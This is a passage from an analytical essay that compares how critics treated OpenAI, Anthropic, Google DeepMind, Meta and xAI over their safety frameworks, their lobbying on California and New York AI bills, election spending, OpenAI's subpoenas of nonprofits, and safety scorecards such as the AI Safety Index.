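Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

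In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But these tests did not prove that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory trials finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments to act. Some of the highest security standards were also impossible for any company to meet alone.

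Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more concerned about incentives inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the required protections by then without something like a pause that could last years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

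That is a serious argument for changing the policy, but accepting it means admitting that the old policy would probably have failed, since a pause commitment is meant to hold even when pausing would set the company back.

#### What it added

In place of the commitment, Anthropic introduced three measures:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress but that the goals are not hard commitments.
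- **Risk Reports**, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version leaves out a lot. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.
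- **Promises that depend on rivals** say when it will still wait. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that case and it cannot yet match them.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it redacts a public report. It also guarantees only 200 employees access to an unredacted report, which all employees with regular clearance could previously read. The rest now get a version with minimal redactions.

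#### The reaction

The press treated version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes TIME's report that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Futurism suggested that the company might be following the same course as OpenAI.

Many safety critics were angrier about Anthropic's broken promise than about its new policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had told him to hold Anthropic to it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, said that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stronger ones.

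Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of this was fair. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now said he had meant only that the policy stated them clearly, and that he had never claimed Anthropic couldn't change them. Karnofsky asked for more specifics about who had promised what, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further and wrote that statements by the company and its employees in 2023 and 2024 had shown "pretty poor judgement".

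Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the exception for rivals had been there from the start, but it applied only when someone else was already creating the danger. Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic was now willing to cross a threshold first. He concluded that it had broken an important promise, though he thought it better to admit this in advance than to change the rules silently just before a release.

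Habryka also thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, because it was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. People in this debate wanted Anthropic to face some consequences for having said it would pause, but hardly any of them wanted it to pause purely because it had said so.

Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They valued the new reports, but worried that Anthropic would be assessing itself and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. Chris Painter of METR also liked the reports, but he worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

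### xAI's late framework

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. It said it would release an updated version within three months, missed that date, and published the final framework on 20 August 2025. Since Grok 4 came out in July, xAI launched its most powerful model of that year up to then under a draft.

METR says the framework relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a company's judgement that a model is "sufficiently safe", but a model can pass a benchmark and still be dangerous in ways the benchmark does not measure. xAI was not among the six companies where GovAI found a marginal-risk clause.

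xAI had never been known for a pause commitment, so nobody could accuse it of abandoning a long-standing one. But it did break a promise by missing its deadline, and that was easier to judge than anything OpenAI changed that April.

### Size, company or promise

Neither the size of a change nor the company making it appears to be the main reason for critics' reactions. Anthropic's marginal-risk clause of October 2024 was easier to use than OpenAI's of April 2025 and replaced a much narrower exception, but it drew no more criticism. Anthropic's version 3.0, however, provoked accusations of betrayal that go well beyond what Adler or Etzioni said about OpenAI.

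What each company had promised explains more of the difference in criticism. Anthropic had told people that its policy would restrain it, and some of them had defended the company or gone to work there partly for that reason. Google DeepMind had carefully avoided the word "commit", so critics could call its first framework weak but could not say the company had gone back on it.

More visible changes also drew more attention. Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly, and OpenAI gave its clause a heading. Smaller changes got less attention, though critics noticed some of them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. That month a forum post accused the company of *quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, much the same complaint Adler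 had made about OpenAI in April.

Other companies besides Anthropic retreated in 2026, as reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July index complained, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August. The usual charge is that critics were harder on OpenAI, but at least one reader of Mowshowitz's essay was distressed that they punished Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than they punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety". That description of OpenAI is a caricature, since its marginal-risk clause was stricter than Anthropic's. But the reader did identify a real problem. If critics judge companies by their promises, a company can avoid the worst criticism by promising very little.

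## Lobbying and legal pressure on critics

Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI has since opposed one major state law on such models and tried to soften another. Google and Meta often lobbied for the same things, but they had not asked for regulation as prominently. In 2025 OpenAI also used a lawsuit to demand private records from nonprofits that had criticised it. Similar conduct by its rivals is harder to find.

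### What each company wanted from the same laws

A dash in the table marks a gap in the public record. The company may still have lobbied in private.

| Law or contest | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign | Signed only the safety chapter | Signed |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk personally backed it | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favourable |
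| California's SB 53, 2025 | Asked for a way to be exempt | – | Called it a positive step once it passed | – | Endorsed |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed the signed version | – | – | – | A co-founder criticised a draft; the company welcomed the signed version |
| Federal override of state laws, 2025 | Asked for it | Asked for it | Lobbied for a ten-year ban on state rules | – | Opposed the ten-year ban |
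| 2026 elections | Its president was a major donor | – | Funded its own political groups | – | Gave millions to an allied nonprofit; its chief executive also gave |

In Europe, OpenAI behaved much like Google and better than Meta. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. Google and Microsoft had also pressed for lighter rules. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code of practice that explains how to comply with the act. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the law. Some critics, citing unnamed policymakers, allege that Anthropic privately opposed compulsory safety frameworks in Europe using the same arguments as OpenAI.

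In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to pass it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban and asked for a national transparency law instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, by July 2026 the two companies wanted similar things from the federal government and differed more over state laws.

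### Two letters about SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required companies to write a safety and security protocol, much like a safety framework, for any model that cost more than $100 million to train. California could have sued a company whose protocol fell short. The bill split the industry, and nearly everyone in Silicon Valley took a position on it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the bill on 21 August 2024, a few weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

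OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it was joining "other AI labs" in opposing it. It argued mainly that biological and chemical weapons are a national security matter, which the federal government has the expertise to handle. It also warned that state rules could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. OpenAI listed three federal bills it supported. By its description, they would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and pay for AI education, so none would have required developers to do anything. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

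Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Anthropic (2024) praised the bill for making companies adopt protocols and be honest about them, but still had concerns about the auditing rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

The legislature had already changed the bill by then, partly at Anthropic's request. In July, Anthropic (2024) had said it would not support the bill as it stood, and asked California to:

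- sue over a company's safety practices only after a catastrophe, unless the company had no protocol, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk;
- scrap the proposed state agency for frontier models;
- stop requiring cloud providers to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power;
- protect fewer whistleblowers;
- give companies 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.

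Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. In return, it accepted that a company should share liability if flaws in its protocol contributed to a disaster.

Anthropic's critics saw its amendments as an attempt to weaken or kill the bill while appearing to support it. Max Tegmark called them "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook", because they touched the work of many committees, each of which would get another chance to block the bill. Others suspected that Anthropic objected to the rule on cloud customers because it would have burdened Amazon, a major investor. They also complained that Anthropic got nearly everything it wanted but never formally supported the bill.

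Critics are right that Anthropic avoided formally endorsing the bill. Its July letter said "support if amended" in the subject line, while the August one gave only the bill's number and sponsor, which is not how companies normally register support in Sacramento. But some critics overstate what Anthropic asked for. The July letter proposed making protocols compulsory and listed three situations in which the state could act before a disaster, yet these critics say Anthropic opposed any protocol requirement and any enforcement before a disaster. They also count only one of Anthropic's main requests as wholly unmet, but Anthropic said lawmakers had not addressed its concerns about cloud customers, whistleblowers or reporting deadlines.

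In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former OpenAI researchers William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it when lawmakers produced some. Altman had asked for federal licensing, not a state law, so his position was not strictly contradictory. Still, OpenAI opposed a bill much milder than what he had described to the Senate, and supported federal bills that were even milder.

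Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, so OpenAI's position was no worse than theirs. Saunders and Kokotajlo chose to criticize OpenAI because they had worked there and knew it best. But if the complaint is hypocrisy, it also applies to Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. Meta had made fewer such statements and is harder to call hypocritical, although its opposition did just as much to stop the bill.

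To its credit, OpenAI told its staff they were free to sign a petition in favour of the bill, as Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later pointed out.

### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower. Its 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents was the one Anthropic had asked for in 2024, and the bill as a whole resembled Anthropic's proposal from that year, without the added liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. No other large developer had endorsed it by then. But because the bill was close to Anthropic's own proposal, the endorsement doesn't show that the company had become more willing to accept strict rules.

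OpenAI says that it did not oppose SB 53 and only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards. In a letter to Newsom that August, it asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had helped draft SB 53, called this an attempt to "gut" the bill. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, thought the letter was in deeply bad faith and rejected OpenAI's claim that it had not opposed the bill.

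OpenAI's description is true only in that it never asked Newsom for a veto. OpenAI already met both conditions it had proposed, so it would have avoided the state's requirements. Google and Anthropic had also signed the EU code and would have avoided them too, so OpenAI was not asking for an advantage over its closest rivals. But it was asking for much less regulation than Anthropic was publicly willing to accept.

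Anthropic and OpenAI took more similar positions on New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that the bill was a risk to smaller companies because it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations. One of the bill's sponsors called this misleading, correctly noting that the draft covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. Critics still cite Clark's remark as evidence that Anthropic misrepresents bills it dislikes. Both companies welcomed the version that New York's governor signed that December.

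By July 2026 Anthropic was supporting stricter rules than it had wanted in 2024. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and public reports on the results, and would let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. This is better evidence than SB 53 that the two companies differ, because in 2024 Anthropic had argued that the state should mostly wait for a disaster before suing.

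### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

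Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Amodei gave $1 million to the opposing network, Public First, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with that network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The gift could still help fund campaigns indirectly, since paying for a group's other work can free up the rest of its money for them.

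The networks' most expensive race was that of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using election records, puts the total at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of what the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

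Reports often describe Leading the Future as OpenAI's group. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, refers to super PACs "backed by OpenAI", whereas Sledge says more precisely that OpenAI's president and the company's investors funded the network. Brockman, the president, gave his own money, but he may not have acted very independently of the company, since Mowshowitz describes Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, as the super PAC's architect. Altman distanced himself somewhat from the strategy in October 2026, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

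Meta is a simpler case because the company funded its own super PACs. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million, mostly on state races. The $79 million total counts only congressional races, so it leaves out state spending like this. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes groups on both sides of the debate spending on state races. If a critic objects to AI companies using money to block regulation, Meta's spending should count for more than OpenAI's, because Meta made the decision as a company.

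### The subpoenas

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its founding mission by pursuing profit. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of harassment. A company in a lawsuit can subpoena relevant records from people outside the case, who must comply or challenge the demand. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it. At least seven had reported receiving subpoenas by October, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, including Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

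A sheriff's deputy served Calvin, of Encode, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. Encode had three full-time employees and had filed a brief in Musk's case against OpenAI, arguing that stopping the company's restructuring would serve the public interest. Some of the subpoena's nine requests, such as one for records of any donation from Musk, fitted OpenAI's explanation that it was looking for his influence. Others went much further. OpenAI asked for all of Encode's funding sources, all its documents about OpenAI's governance, and all its documents about SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating, "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

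Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also got a subpoena at home. According to Fortune (2025), he said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

#### Kwon's defence

Kwon replied that Encode had joined active litigation on Musk's side, so it should have expected a subpoena. OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He said that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that many deputies also serve legal papers part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He published the full list of requests so that people could judge for themselves, and noted that Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53.

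Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, agreed that OpenAI's countersuit gave it a right to information about Musk's alleged harassment, provided its requests were narrow and well founded. But he said that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit for filing a brief, and that Encode's brief already disclosed its funding. LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs in the case. In its subpoenas to these groups and Encode, OpenAI asked about its own governance, and it also asked LASST about SB 1047. All four groups had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

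Page's argument is stronger than Kwon's. A company looking for evidence of Musk's funding would need records of donations from him and correspondence with him, but not everything a small group had written about a transparency bill. Kwon's point that lawyers start with broad demands and narrow them later is a fair description of litigation, but a nonprofit with three employees still has to pay a lawyer to get the demands narrowed.

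The reporter Timothy Lee called the subpoenas a "scorched-earth" tactic and said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought aggressive lawyers might have acted without much supervision. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the term "scorched-earth" was extremely hyperbolic.

#### Dissent and the outcome in court

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he accepted that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but warned that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam compared the affair with the agreements that had threatened departing employees' equity. OpenAI corrected those agreements once they became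 public, but this time Kwon defended the company's actions. Mowshowitz wrote that a prompt apology from Altman would have roughly halved his concern.

The argument over Encode's records seems to have ended without a ruling. Calvin's lawyers objected to the requests, he says OpenAI never answered, and Kwon later confirmed that the period for gathering evidence had closed. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in a related ruling in August 2025, a magistrate judge stopped OpenAI for the time being from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late, according to Semafor, but that verdict doesn't settle who was funding OpenAI's critics.

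### Whether rivals were behind the critics

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that an OpenAI representative told nonprofits on a call that they were "funded by our competitors". Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said that the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them and that their backers might own stakes in rivals worth billions.

OpenAI's published evidence that Musk was funding its critics was weak. Its lawyers noticed that a letter from CANI made arguments similar to Musk's, according to Techreport. They also found that CANI's president lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said the street used to be called Tesla Street and Musk knew nothing about it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. CANI denied taking Musk's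 money and said its donors included relatives of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer turned whistleblower who died in 2024. Calvin said Encode had never spoken to Musk, and Johnston said he wished Musk were funding him.

Some of OpenAI's critics had ties to its rivals. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Musk's xAI. These links could justify asking about Musk's influence, but they don't show that he paid for the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. A ten-year-old donation is weak evidence of what a group was doing in 2025.

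The groups' criticism of Musk and his company also counts against the theory that he secretly backed them. Page noted that Encode, LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had all publicly criticised Musk. In May 2025, months before OpenAI's subpoenas became public, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its deadline for publishing its finished safety framework. The Future of Life Institute later gave xAI a failing grade. If Musk had been funding these groups, he would have been paying for repeated attacks on his own company's safety record, which goes beyond the little criticism a secret backer might tolerate for the sake of appearances.

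OpenAI returned to the theme in April 2026, when Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk. Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* reports that Kwon accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against the company and cited a New Yorker report that Musk had hired investigators to look into Altman's private life. If the New Yorker is right, OpenAI had good reason to think that Musk was working against it by underhand means. But hiring investigators is different from funding nonprofits. OpenAI itself also said in an August 2025 court filing that Zuckerberg had not joined Musk's takeover bid, according to The American Bazaar.

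The clearest case of a rival funding political opponents of OpenAI's leaders came later, when Anthropic announced its gifts to the nonprofit associated with Public First, which was set up to counter a network that Brockman helped to fund. OpenAI was therefore right that a competitor might pay for advocacy it disliked, but it has produced no evidence that a competitor was paying the groups it subpoenaed.

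### What other developers did to their critics

Musk's companies have gone further than OpenAI in one respect. They have sued nonprofits for damages, which is a heavier threat to a small nonprofit than a demand for documents. X, his social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 after the group reported on hate speech there. A judge dismissed the case the next year and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X also sued Media Matters, which had reported that advertisements were appearing beside extremist posts, and that case was still open when xAI bought X in March 2025. Both groups were criticizing social media, not AI safety, and X filed both suits before xAI owned it.

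Meta has also used legal pressure. In March 2025 it won an emergency order from an arbitrator that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. She had signed a non-disparagement agreement, so her case is closer to OpenAI's treatment of departing employees than to the subpoenas. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not publicly known to have made similar legal demands of outside critics, although Anthropic's severance agreements had restricted what some former staff could say.

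OpenAI was not the only developer to put legal pressure on critics, but of the five developers, it appears to be the only one known to have demanded documents about an AI safety bill from the people campaigning for it. The strong reaction from safety critics is therefore easy to explain without a double standard. Some of them also objected to Musk's behaviour. Mowshowitz called both OpenAI's subpoenas and many of Musk's suits against OpenAI "lawfare", and said that one did not excuse the other.

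A few commentators openly asked for a stricter standard. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, wrote that OpenAI's legal tactics should meet a higher standard because the company would soon have exclusive access to fleets of AI agents that could do lawyers' work. Mowshowitz agreed and extended the higher standard to everything OpenAI does while it remains the dominant lab. He also thought Altman did many things better than the typical head of a large tech company would. Hammond's reason applies to any developer with such agents, so anyone who accepts it should now ask the same restraint of Google and Anthropic.

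## How the same judges treated all the companies

Scorecards apply one set of criteria to several companies, so they show how the same judges treated OpenAI and its rivals. On four such scorecards, OpenAI ranked first once, second twice and third once.

### Promises, frameworks and practices

OpenAI ranked first when Wang and colleagues scored companies on how well they kept their White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company had brought in outside red-teamers or reported its model's limitations. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and then settled their disagreements with their co-authors. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The sixteen signatories averaged 53 percent, or about 16 criteria.

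OpenAI led Anthropic by a single criterion, and the two researchers had at first disagreed on 117 of their 480 scores. A different reading of one commitment could have put the companies level. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers applied this leniency to every company. The missing and late system cards of 2025 came after the study's cut-off.

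SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, looked only at safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the passage and reasoning behind each score, so companies can dispute specific judgments. Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, against a median of 18. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent.

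Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI higher than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, but lower on governance, partly because Anthropic's framework puts a named officer in charge and OpenAI's does not. They criticised both companies' marginal-risk clauses for measuring safeguards against rivals' practices, and quoted Anthropic's rather than OpenAI's. They gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI 50 percent each on promising to halt development if safeguards fell short. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it had before it dropped its pause commitment.

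OpenAI got its worst result on AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, where it came third in July 2025, behind Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on assessing risks and well ahead on sharing information about them, by 32 percent to 13. But it trailed on supporting safety research, by 37 percent to 56, and scored zero for planning, where Google DeepMind got 26 percent. If the scorecard had covered only risk assessment and information sharing, OpenAI would have ranked above Google DeepMind.

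| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | 80.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 66.7% | Did not sign |
| Stelling and colleagues, safety frameworks | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| AI Lab Watch, safety practices | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of criteria matters even more for Meta. It narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but scored only a quarter as much as Google DeepMind on AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on written commitments. Meta's framework describes threats in detail, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. But Google DeepMind does more of the research and reporting that earn points on other scorecards.

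### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its index four times, which makes it possible to see how one organisation's view of OpenAI changed. The institute gathers evidence about each company and sends it to a panel of outside experts. They give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, out of six:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
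- existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The reviewers decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence should count. The institute asks them to grade against an absolute standard, not to rank the companies. It then averages their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

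| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) | F (0.65) | D- (0.75) |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) |
| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.10) | D (1.17) |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

OpenAI was third in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), overtook Google DeepMind the following July, and has stayed second since. Its score has risen by 0.96 points over the four editions, more than that of any of the other four companies. Its latest fall from C+ to C reflects a drop of only 0.03 points, which took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute gives OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place in its text and a C in another.

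The panel has sometimes recommended that other companies follow OpenAI's example. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. The institute added that OpenAI had published the policy only after the press revealed the company's restrictive non-disparagement terms.

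The same edition recommended that OpenAI rebuild the safety staff it had lost and recommit to its original mission. That advice compared OpenAI with its own past, while the advice on whistleblowing compared the other companies with OpenAI. This difference is in the advice, however, and the institute asked the judges to base their grades on a fixed standard.

By December 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind were getting much the same criticism. In its second *AI Safety Index* (2025) of the year, the institute told both companies, in identical words, to reduce their lobbying against state safety laws. It also told both to do more to prevent psychological harm to users. It separately rebuked OpenAI for being too adversarial towards alleged victims, and Google DeepMind for its association with Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits over similar harms.

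The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) scored OpenAI at least as high as Google DeepMind in all six domains. The reviewers praised OpenAI's outside testing and the broad range of risks it assesses. They criticized it because its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and because outside testers finished their work only after staff had been using a model widely for some time. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so the second criticism relied on information that its rivals had not disclosed about themselves.

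The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening their pledges to pause. One reviewer particularly blamed Anthropic, which was in first place, writing that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That was probably the panel's harshest comment on any of the five developers' frameworks.

### Bias in the grading

The institute's reviewers know which company they are grading, so their opinion of it could affect how they read the evidence. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Such reviewers may well be strict, but a gloomy view of AI lowers every company's grade, so it doesn't explain why one company ranks below another.

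OpenAI could object more specifically that Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers in 2026, founded and runs Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, along with the institute. Encode had also helped draft SB 53, and the index grades companies on how they engage with safety legislation. The reviewers' summary takes the critics' side of a disputed point by describing OpenAI as "opposing SB 53".

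The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. That is hard to accept in Revanur's case. She may have graded OpenAI fairly, but a company would normally expect the head of an organisation it had recently subpoenaed to step aside. Outsiders can't check what difference she made, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

If all seven reviewers graded every domain and one of them always marked OpenAI a full letter too low, correcting this would raise OpenAI's score by a seventh of a point, from 2.28 to about 2.42. If only three reviewers graded each domain, the same correction would add a third of a point, raising the score to about 2.61. In both cases OpenAI would regain its C+ and still come second, behind Anthropic on 2.66.

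The timing doesn't suggest revenge either. Revanur was already on the panel in July 2025, before the subpoenas became public. In the next edition, which came after the subpoenas were public and covered evidence up to 8 November, OpenAI's overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 and its governance grade from C- to C+. The comparison is rough, because by then the panel had gained two members and OpenAI had completed its restructuring.

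#### Credit for disclosure

All four scorecards depend heavily on what companies reveal, which usually helps OpenAI. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes little can score below one that tests less and publishes more. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company may not keep the promises in its framework, citing xAI's missing model card for Grok 4.

The latest index shows how this may work. Meta had not answered the institute's questionnaire in December 2025, but it did in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began and fell from fourth to seventh, losing ground mainly in governance and information sharing. But Meta also did more testing, and reviewers condemned xAI after its chatbot reportedly produced sexual images of children. Still, a company can probably gain or lose a few places depending on whether it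 answers the questionnaire.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. This could affect Meta's older grades, but hardly OpenAI's. The argument is weaker for severe misuse, since a customer who wants help with a weapon will not add safety controls.

#### Anthropic's rising grade

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after the company dropped its pause commitment, which is more awkward for the institute. OpenAI stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind fell to C. The reviewers said Anthropic's framework was the most detailed and provided for outside reviews. Those are reasonable grounds for a high grade, but they don't fit well with the complaint that Anthropic had undermined everyone else's frameworks. OpenAI could fairly ask whether its own grade would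 have risen if it had abandoned such a well-known promise.

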